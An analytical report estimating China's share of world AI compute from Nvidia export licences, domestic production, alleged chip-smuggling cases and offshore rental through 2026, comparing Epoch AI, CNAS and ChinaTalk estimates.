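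Chinese regulators told companies to stop buying the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another slowed-down Nvidia chip. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress, suggests that Beijing may have wanted to push companies towards domestic chips, or may have been holding out for permission to buy a better Nvidia chip, the B30A. Nvidia had planned the B30A as half of its top Blackwell chip at about half the price.

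The July reversal and the revenue-sharing deal led to few H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth, according to a summary of its earnings call by VectorShift, which is at most 2.5 percent of what it had thought possible. That would have bought around 4,000 chips, or 600 H100e. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $57 billion, according to its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

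### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD the similar MI325X, in exchange for 25 percent of the proceeds, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. This was a much larger concession than allowing H20 sales again. The H200 does 6.7 times as much arithmetic as the H20 and was a standard product that Nvidia also sold to American customers. By the autumn of 2026, it was two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips.

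The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, replaced a presumption that the government would refuse a licence with a case-by-case review. Its limits are 21,000 for total processing performance (TPP) and 6,500 gigabytes a second for memory bandwidth. The MI325X is just under both, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. A B30A, with a reported TPP of about 30,000, would be well over the TPP limit.

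An exporter has to meet several further conditions:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from American customers.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed 50 percent of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.
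- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use, and the exporter must list remote users based in China and seven other places.

The rule covers only exports from the United States, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains. The government still presumes that it will refuse a licence for the same chips if they go to China from a third country. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring the chips to the United States before sending them on to China.

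That detour also let the government collect its 25 percent as a tariff, charged when the chips entered the country, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which had made the earlier 15 percent arrangement legally doubtful. An import tariff avoids at least that objection.

### How many H200s reached China

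US approval of H200 sales led to few deliveries at first. Bloomberg Law's report on the January rule noted that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, thought China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Six months later, Washington had licensed sales to more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The approved buyers eventually numbered ten, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

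Beijing relaxed its position slightly in the summer. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a July report by The Information that Chinese officials told several companies they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The approvals could total fewer than 200,000 chips, and the officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference where possible. Several large internet companies then received about 10,000 H200s each.

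Nvidia's accounts show the same modest increase. In August 2026 Nvidia left Chinese data-centre compute out of its revenue forecast for the quarter ending 25 October, but it then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China that quarter. The forecast was therefore too cautious to be evidence of zero sales. Still, the sales to China were only 2.2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

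The number of chips has to be estimated from their price. CNA reports that a server with eight H200s cost about $300,000 on China's unofficial market in late 2025, or about $37,500 per chip. Nvidia's price for the chip alone was presumably lower. Assuming $25,000 to $37,500 each, $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 to 96,000 H200s, each equal to one H100e. That may be too high, because the Hopper family includes the H20 and Nvidia didn't say how much of the revenue came from the H200, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) warns. If all the revenue came from H20s, it would represent only about 30,000 H100e.

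In November 2026, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 more H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips would already have passed the American controls. They would also count towards the 50 percent cap, so the exports would be legal only if Nvidia had shipped at least 1.2 million H200s to American customers. That is possible, because Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips outside China by October 2025.

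The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue, though. At $25,000 each, the chips would be worth $15 billion, six times the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may not have recorded most of them as sold, or the unnamed sources may have overstated the number. Either way, nobody was running AI models on them. An estimate that uses customs records and counts Hong Kong as part of China could include them by mistake.

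On 17 November, Kress announced that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang, the main advocate of sales to China, resigned five days earlier. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia again left Chinese data-centre compute out of its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027.

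Nvidia's decision probably did China little harm in the short run. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had already refused most of the deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If Beijing later lets in the chips held in Hong Kong, China might still receive those that Nvidia has already handed over.

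### Which decisions moved the total

The effect of each decision on China's share depends on how large the world's stock was when the chips arrived. Epoch AI's data imply a stock of 2 to 3 million H100e at the end of 2023 and about 9 million in April 2025. If growth continued at 2.5-fold a year, the stock was about 42 million in late October 2026. The first two rows use the sales estimates for Nvidia's Chinese models, and the others convert the revenue and chip numbers above:

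| Decision | Nvidia compute that followed (H100e) | Share of the world stock at the time |
|---|---|---|
| The October 2022 rule left the A800 and H800 legal | 154,000 | 5–8% |
| The October 2023 rule left the H20 legal until April 2025 | 224,000 | 2.5% |
| Washington allowed the H20 again in July 2025 (sales to October 2025) | About 600 | Under 0.01% |
| Washington approved the H200 (sales from August to October 2026) | Up to 96,000 | About 0.2% |
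| Beijing admits the H200s held in Hong Kong (hypothetical) | 600,000 | 1.4% |

The 2022 loophole let fewer H100e into China than the H20 did, but it mattered most relative to the size of the world's stock of AI compute at the time. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed the loophole in October 2023, which cut the average computing power of the Nvidia chips China could legally buy from about two thirds of an H100's to less than a sixth.

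The older purchases are now a very small share of the world's AI compute. The A800s, H800s and H20s together equal 378,000 H100e, which was 1.9 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and about 0.9 percent by October 2026. If the stock keeps growing at this rate, even the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would fall to about half a percent of it within a year or so.

A decision about one batch of chips can therefore move China's share by a percentage point or two at most, and only for a short time. To hold its share, China would need to import or make more compute every year. H20 sales grew quickly, and if Nvidia could have replaced the H20 with a faster chip for China each year, its sales there might have kept pace with the world total. The limits on TPP prevent that because they stay fixed while Nvidia's other chips improve.

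### Workstation cards

Nvidia can still sell some less powerful products in China without a licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards at about $11,400 each, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, an October 2026 Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Nvidia makes this card for engineers' and designers' workstations, but the Chinese companies mainly want it for inference.

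The orders would be worth more than $35 billion, twice what Nvidia earned from the H20 before the ban. But one source said Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10 percent of them. Another said it could make at most 3 million of the cards for the world in 2027, while Chinese customers had asked for more than 6 million. Commercial shipments should begin in early 2027, according to UA.News' *ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent order $35bn in Nvidia cards*.

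The rules limit the card's compute, because chips not designed or marketed for data centres avoid the main licence requirement only if their TPP is below 4,800. Each card is therefore worth at most 0.3 H100e. If Nvidia fills 10 percent of 6 million orders, China would get at most about 180,000 H100e. The world's stock should be around 50 million H100e by the end of 2026, so the cards would add less than 0.4 percent. If China received all 3 million cards, leaving none for other buyers, the total could reach 900,000 H100e.

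### The rule on remote access

The latest change in US policy is a rule, announced on 15 November 2026, that restricts how foreign data centres provide computing power to Chinese companies. The US government had generally allowed such rentals before. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies getting round the existing controls through data centres in third countries.

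An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s, so the rule would cover any cluster large enough to train a leading model. Linked data centres count as one. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later starts providing that much compute to such a company (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

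The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many shipments to American-owned companies. It also tightens the checks chip manufacturers must make on their customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sophgo's orders at TSMC on Huawei's behalf showed why such checks matter. The rule took effect on 19 November, but the government is accepting comments until January 2027.

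The legal basis of the remote-access rule is uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, since the customer receives no chip or software. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government has now claimed that authority without the law. A data-centre company could use this history to challenge the rule in court.

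If the rule survives, it could affect more compute than all the H200 decisions have. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA. The H200 sales of late 2026 were worth about $10 billion a year. Kress expected no loss of revenue, since other customers were waiting for the same chips. In that case, China's share would fall both because it lost the chips and because its competitors gained them. China's Ministry of Commerce promised countermeasures but didn't say what they would be.

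### Do sales slow Huawei or strengthen China?

People who favour selling chips to China argue that a ban leaves the Chinese market to Huawei. Chinese developers would write software for Huawei's chips, and Huawei could use the revenue to develop better ones and compete with Nvidia abroad. In an April 2026 podcast interview, Huang called giving up the Chinese market a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the January rule on similar grounds, saying controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

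Opponents reply that the sales give China compute that it can't make for itself. In October 2025 the Institute for Progress, which favours tighter controls, estimated how sales of the B30A would affect the compute that each country acquired in 2026. It assumed that American companies would design 6.89 million B300-equivalents, with three quarters of those not sold to China going to the United States, and that Chinese companies would make 167,000:

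| Scenario for 2026 | US compute acquired, relative to China's |
|---|---|
| No sales and no smuggling | 31 times |
| No sales, 4 percent of US chips smuggled | 11.7 times |
| Nvidia's sales to China return to their share before the controls | 4.0 times |
| All US chip companies sell as much as the most aggressive scenario allows | 0.9 times |

The first row is 5.17 million divided by 167,000. China's own output is so small that every million chips it imports changes the ratio a lot. The last two rows are a poor guide to the H200, because the B30A is nearly twice as fast and the government never approved it. They also assume Beijing would let Chinese companies buy as many chips as they wanted.

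That assumption was wrong, and people on both sides of the argument had made it. The Institute for Progress expected Beijing to lift its restrictions soon if it wanted to avoid falling further behind. They were still in place a year later, when unofficial prices for H200 servers had tripled and Huawei's customers were waiting months for chips. Advocates of sales expected American chips to keep China dependent on American technology, but sales can't do that if Beijing turns most of the chips away.

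How Beijing wanted companies to use the chips it did admit makes the case for sales look even weaker. It reportedly approved H200s for training, where Chinese chips perform worst, and wanted companies to use domestic chips for inference. Under such a policy, American chips fill the gap in China's supply and take little business from Huawei. Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI data-centre chips had fallen from a near monopoly to effectively zero. He had an obvious interest in blaming the US controls, but Beijing's limits also contributed.

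Larger Nvidia sales also probably wouldn't have reduced Huawei's output so far. Huawei is short of memory and already has more orders than it can fill, so it could probably have sold every chip it made even if the 600,000 H200s had entered China, though perhaps at lower prices. Huawei's output nearly tripled in 2025, and the H20 was still on sale for the first few months of that year.

The effect on software is harder to dismiss. DeepSeek has published software for running its models on Ascend chips, and Meituan has trained a large model on domestic chips. Chinese companies might have put less effort into this if they could have relied on Nvidia. But some would have wanted a domestic alternative even when Nvidia's chips were available, because US policy was unpredictable. Within eight months, Washington banned the H20, allowed it again and then replaced it with a better chip.

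The evidence that sales add compute is stronger. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's H20 sales added about 164,000 H100e in China, nearly as much as the 180,000 that Huawei made in 2024. The H200s in Hong Kong would add two thirds as much compute as Huawei is expected to make in 2026. They also contain 3.6 million stacks of HBM, almost twice what the Chinese manufacturer CXMT was expected to produce that year. Chinese companies want these chips, and Beijing could still let them in.

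## How much compute reaches China by smuggling or is rented abroad?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably moved several hundred thousand H100e of AI chips into China. Chinese companies also rented perhaps 900,000 H100e abroad in early 2026. Both figures are uncertain. The most detailed smuggling estimate has a central value of 660,000 H100e and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of its case evidence comes from two sets of allegations that no court has fully tested.

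### Scaling up from what is visible

Researchers can estimate how many chips are smuggled into China by adding up the known cases and dividing by the fraction of smuggling that is detected. If investigators know of 100 smuggled chips and usually detect a quarter of those smuggled, the total is about 400. The fraction is uncertain because nobody can count the undetected cases. Researchers can also multiply the number of sellers in the market where the chips end up by the amount each one sells. This avoids most of the guesswork about detection, but sellers may exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips.

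Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses both methods. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so estimates of the two steps should roughly agree:

| Chips smuggled through 2025 | Median (H100e) | 90 percent range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Estimated from resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
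| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The ranges come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the resulting total.

### From alleged cases to a total

The diversion estimate starts from a dozen alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts that are known to have failed. Supermicro, an American server maker, and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, account for nearly nine tenths of the compute:

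| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Servers from Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Chips missing from Megaspeed's data centres | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | About 28,000 | About 28,000 |
| **Total, as published** | **157,000** | **282,000** |

Some of these allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips, arrived. Using the middle of each range reduces the total to about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI then subtracts about 20 percent for errors in the reporting, which leaves 152,000.

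The next step is to divide by the detection rate. Epoch AI's central value is about 25 percent, which it chose partly by analogy with tax evasion (25 percent detected) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Its range is 10 to 80 percent in the main text, though a note gives 10 to 60. Dividing 152,000 by different rates gives:

| Assumed detection rate | Smuggled compute (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
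| 25% | 610,000 |
| 50% | 300,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

This simple calculation comes close to Epoch AI's median and reproduces almost all of its range. Two people who agree about every known case could still make estimates that differ by a factor of eight.

Investigators may discover only a small share of smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist (2025) report in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Chinese law and a US-China agreement also reportedly limit what the bureau can investigate inside China. But Epoch AI notes that investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can often reconstruct the earlier shipments, so they may discover far more chips than they intercept.

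A single detection rate for all cases is also questionable, because a plan to buy billions of dollars' worth of servers leaves more traces than a broker with 300 chips. If investigators have found only a quarter of the trade, and two giant schemes make up most of what they found, then about six more schemes of that size should still be hidden, which is possible. If they had instead found every giant scheme and a quarter of the small ones, the total would be only about 220,000 H100e. This assumption is extreme, but the truth could well lie between it and Epoch AI's.

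Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true figure is above 300,000 H100e. Its diversion estimate doesn't justify that confidence, since the published median and range suggest roughly a one-in-five chance of a lower total. The case for a minimum that high depends on the resale evidence.

### Counting sellers in China

In 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors of banned chips and spoke to 25 of them. *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell such chips and spoke to 11. One vendor described orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000.

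From this evidence, Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 sellers were active in 2024 and that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Typical values of 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each would give a total of 120,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling, so Epoch AI assumes that only 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through sellers, which raises the total to nearly 150,000. A few very large sellers would push it higher.

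The evidence for 2025 covers fewer sellers but bigger deals. The *Financial Times* reported more than $1 billion of sales between April and July, while the US ban on H20 sales gave buyers another reason to look elsewhere. One company, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold nearly $400 million worth. Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion bought about 24,000 chips, equivalent to about 44,000 H100e because so many were Blackwells, which are more powerful than H100s.

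These figures could be too high if brokers sell to each other or several shops advertise the same stock, and too low if the largest buyers never use the open market.

Epoch AI gives the diversion estimate more weight than the resale estimate, but the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale estimate. This is because Epoch AI averages random draws from two distributions with long upper tails, so an occasional draw of 2 million raises the average much more than a draw of 200,000 lowers it. Averaging also narrows the range, because an extreme draw from one distribution is usually paired with an ordinary draw from the other.

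The narrower range is justified only if the two methods' errors are mostly independent. But five cases appear on both lists, and Epoch AI can't tell how many of the chips the *Financial Times* saw on sale came from the alleged Supermicro scheme. Someone unsure which method to trust would get a range of roughly 200,000 to 2 million H100e.

### What courts and companies have said since

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. The indictment says that a company in Southeast Asia ordered far more servers than it could store or use, and that brokers sent most of them on. It alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025.

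One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Prosecutors say he helped set up dummy servers to show a US inspector in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China. Workers allegedly loosened serial-number labels with hair dryers and moved them to the dummies.

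Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to begin on 2 November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the third defendant is a fugitive and that investigators traced servers through a Thai company to Alibaba, which denies receiving them. Supermicro isn't a defendant. After an independent review in August, the company said its current senior managers hadn't known about the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

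Sun's plea makes it very likely that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many of the servers reached China. Epoch AI's assumption that between half and all of them did still seems reasonable.

The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 in its inspections. The missing 50,000 could be in China, but they could also be in storage or at sites the inspections didn't cover.

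Megaspeed denies trading chips illegally and says Nvidia and officials from the United States and Malaysia inspected it and found no wrongdoing, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that his ministry had too little evidence to open an investigation into Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. The ministry later clarified that it hadn't cleared either company. Malaysian police have been looking into chip diversion more generally since April 2025.

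Singapore's police are investigating whether servers that companies declared as bound for Malaysia went elsewhere. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) reports that in February 2026 police concluded they had insufficient evidence of such offences by Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. They warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information about her role, and barred her from returning to Singapore. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. The ministry says Supermicro has cooperated only to a limited extent. Supermicro says it has been responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

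On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them goods covered by US export rules, and the government will usually refuse it. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't claim that any took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), so the listing doesn't establish that the 50,000 chips went to China. The Commerce and Justice Departments have also confirmed that they are investigating Megaspeed for possible crimes, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

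The Megaspeed case greatly affects the total because the simple calculation above multiplies the number of chips diverted by four to adjust for the detection rate. The central estimate is about 430,000 H100e if Megaspeed diverted nothing and about 780,000 if it diverted all 50,000 chips.

The evidence is stronger for some of the smaller cases. A Texas man, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Investigators seized some of the chips and stopped other shipments. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips that probably reached China, which make up 0.6 percent of the compute on its list.

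### Why the other estimates aren't independent

Grunewald and Fist wrote their study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90 percent range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's analyst Aqib Zakaria started from that figure, projected it through 2025 and arrived at a cumulative 452,000 H100e. Here are the estimates in H100e, as Epoch AI reports them:

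| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total for both years | 90 percent range of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 | – | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | From Grunewald and Fist | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The medians for the two years don't add up exactly to the median for both, which is normal for skewed distributions.

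Epoch AI's total is 47 percent higher than ChinaTalk's in H100 equivalents (H100e) but only 23 percent higher in number of chips, so much of the disagreement is about which chips the smugglers carried. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips in 2025 were Blackwells, because the Supermicro indictment and the *Financial Times* describe large numbers of them.

The three figures draw on overlapping sources, so they don't independently confirm one another. ChinaTalk built directly on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers in 2024 from it. All three also rely on many of the same newspaper investigations, and would all be too high if those reporters met unusually large sellers.

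Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They call these data patchy and likely unreliable. They also report that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than legal ones in the United States and typically arrived within weeks. That would be surprising if only a few thousand were being smuggled in.

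The same two researchers had underestimated the trade before. In October 2023 they gave even odds that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024, less than a tenth of their later estimate. Conditions seem to have changed again, since the price of H200 servers on China's unofficial market had tripled by the autumn of 2026. Smuggling may have become harder, or demand may have grown faster than smuggling. Either way, the 2025 figure is a poor guide to how many chips smugglers moved in 2026.

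### Malaysia's missing exports

Trade statistics provide evidence that is independent of news reports and prosecutions. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

The gap is in the direction smuggling would produce. An exporter in Malaysia has good reason to hide where these chips are going, but a Chinese importer has little reason to hide them from customs because selling them is legal in China.

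But trade statistics often disagree for ordinary reasons. Customs offices usually record imports by the country that made the goods and exports by the final destination known when the goods leave. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a trader in Singapore, who only later finds a buyer in China, Malaysia records an export to Singapore and China records an import from Malaysia. The two countries may also put the same machine in different product categories. Goods that pass through a free-trade zone may not appear in the export figures. Shipping and insurance costs, which usually count only towards the import value, are too small to explain a sixfold difference.

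Some of the servers may also not have contained banned chips, since many servers have no AI chips and Nvidia could legally sell the H20 to China until April 2025. A similar gap in Malaysia's other electronics exports would suggest a bookkeeping difference, while a gap that opened only for expensive servers would suggest smuggling.

Even if the whole $3.2 billion was spent on smuggled chips, it would have bought at most about 180,000 of the 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate. The rest would have to have come by other routes or also be missing from China's import records.

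Individual shipments are much harder to find. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth a total of $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips from July 2025 to January 2026. These records confirm that banned chips still reach China, but they are almost no use for estimating the total.

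### Renting chips abroad

Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia allegedly serve Chinese customers. This was generally legal until November 2026 because US rules restricted chip shipments but not remote use, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains.

If the 50,000 chips missing in the Megaspeed case were found in an Indonesian data centre with Chinese customers, fewer chips would be in China than the smuggling estimate assumes, but Chinese companies would be using just as much compute.

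The best-described example of rental comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report, relayed by Fortune (2025). In March 2025, engineers from a Chinese company flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models on rented servers with Nvidia chips and take the finished models home. The company had first signed its rental contract through a subsidiary in Singapore, according to Tom's Hardware. When Singapore began looking more closely at such deals, the Malaysian data centre asked the company to register a local company instead. Malaysia's trade ministry said at the time that it was verifying the reports.

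This arrangement is more awkward than training in China, but it shows that rented chips can support serious training. Rental is hard to measure because, although customs records can show that chips entered Malaysia, the contract may identify the customer only as a newly registered Malaysian company.

Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, provided financing to Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, which pledged its business as collateral, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. The Commerce Department put both Apex and Megaspeed on the Entity List. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted any restricted chips and plans to challenge the decision. The loan doesn't establish that Alibaba rents Megaspeed's chips, although a large customer might well finance a supplier this way.

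The main estimate of offshore rental, from ChinaTalk, implies that China rented at least 930,000 H100e in April 2026. That would be 4 to 5 percent of the world's compute, about the share Dean assumed for 2024 when he allowed for data centres in Malaysia and Singapore. ChinaTalk's newer model lowers rental's share of China's compute to a fifth, but the amount rented may not have fallen if the total has grown.

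A figure near 930,000 H100e is at least possible. Epoch AI's customs estimates imply that countries other than the United States and China had received roughly 5.8 million H100e by June 2026. Chinese customers would need to be renting about a sixth of that if they rented none in the United States. Megaspeed could account for a noticeable part of the 930,000. The 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia found would be equivalent to between 86,000 H100e (if all were H100s or H200s) and about 215,000 H100e (if all were Blackwells).

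Shipments to Malaysia also look big enough to allow for large-scale smuggling. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems there in March 2025, more than four times as much as a year earlier. If these were all AI servers, that month's shipments would equal roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100e. Smuggling is one possible reason for the surge, but Malaysia was also building data centres, and buyers wanted their chips before new US licensing rules took effect. The export figures don't show how much of Malaysia's compute Chinese companies rent.

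### What the November 2026 rule changes

Rental on this scale now generally requires US permission, because the remote-access rule applies once a Chinese-headquartered company gets the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s.

Some workarounds that Chinese companies have used would no longer help. The rule classifies a company by the location of its ultimate parent, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia counts as Chinese. It also covers access through intermediaries. Suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers and treat missing information as a warning sign, according to the National Law Review. Staying below the threshold would mean splitting 930,000 H100e into more than 1,200 clusters with no links between them.

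Chinese companies could still rent some chips under the rule. BIS will review applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so it could approve some large rentals. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. A company could claim that exemption and use the chips for other work, which outsiders would find hard to check.

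Operators that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. Those that don't risk restrictions on future chip exports, so rented compute may not fall much before the end of 2026. If BIS then refuses most applications, Chinese companies will have a stronger reason to buy smuggled chips, and some foreign operators may be tempted to move their chips into China.

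Better data may come from Malaysia. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Comparing those figures would show whether the imported chips are running in Malaysia, but not who is renting them.

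## Do the assumed and measured shares agree when they count the same thing?

The assumed and measured shares mostly agree. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies were using about 12 to 14 percent of the world's AI compute, including smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, and *AI 2027* had assumed 12 to 14 percent. Part of the agreement is luck, because *AI 2027* overestimated how many chips Chinese companies owned legally and underestimated how many they smuggled or rented. The American shares, 87 percent assumed and 72 percent measured, are not directly comparable because the first is by owner and the second is by location.

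### Adding the smuggled chips

China's legally bought and domestically made chips came to about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. This figure follows from Epoch AI's smuggling study, in which the alleged cases total nearly 300,000 H100e, described as roughly a quarter of China's legal and domestic compute. Adding up the individual chip models gives a similar total of 1.11 million.

The world total is approximate too. Epoch AI's ownership data imply about 20 million H100e. The smuggling study puts 660,000 H100e at roughly 3 percent of the world total, which implies about 22 million. If the total is 21 million, China's 1.2 million is 5.7 percent, in line with the "just over 5 percent" that Epoch AI reports for Chinese owners.

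Smuggled chips add to China's total but not to the world's, which already includes them. Moving them to China gives:

| Smuggled chips (H100e) | China's total (H100e) | Share of 21 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 5.7% |
| 290,000 (low end of the range) | 1.49 million | 7.1% |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.86 million | 8.9% |
| 1.6 million (high end of the range) | 2.8 million | 13.3% |

China's adjusted share is therefore about 9 percent, with a range of 7 to 13. At the high end, more than half of China's compute would be smuggled. The range covers only the uncertainty about smuggling, which matters more than the other inputs. The central figure would be 8 percent with 1.1 million legal H100e and a world total of 22 million, and 9.3 percent with 1.2 million and a total of 20 million.

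This share is nearly the same as a share by location, because most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China, according to Epoch AI. ByteDance and Alibaba wanted 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which might have changed that if the US had approved them. ChinaTalk reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security returned the applications without acting on them.

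### Adding untracked and rented chips

Epoch AI's data also leave out Chinese chip designers other than Huawei. If Huawei makes 80 percent of China's AI compute, as Epoch AI assumes elsewhere, the other Chinese designers would have added about 180,000 H100e to Huawei's 710,000 in 2024 and 2025.

Nobody has counted these chips, so adding them raises the world total as well as China's. China would then have 2.04 million of 21.18 million H100e, or 9.6 percent. If the other designers had made as much compute as Huawei, China would have nearly 12 percent. It seems unlikely that they made that much, because many of them compete with Huawei for the same memory.

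Offshore rental adds more compute, but the estimates are for 2026. ChinaTalk's April estimate implies at least 930,000 H100e. Its November article puts the rented compute China could use to train advanced models at about 1.2 million H100e. It also counts about 700,000 H100e of new capacity between January and October at sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, where the tenants are probably Chinese. Subtracting that growth leaves about 500,000 H100e at the start of the year.

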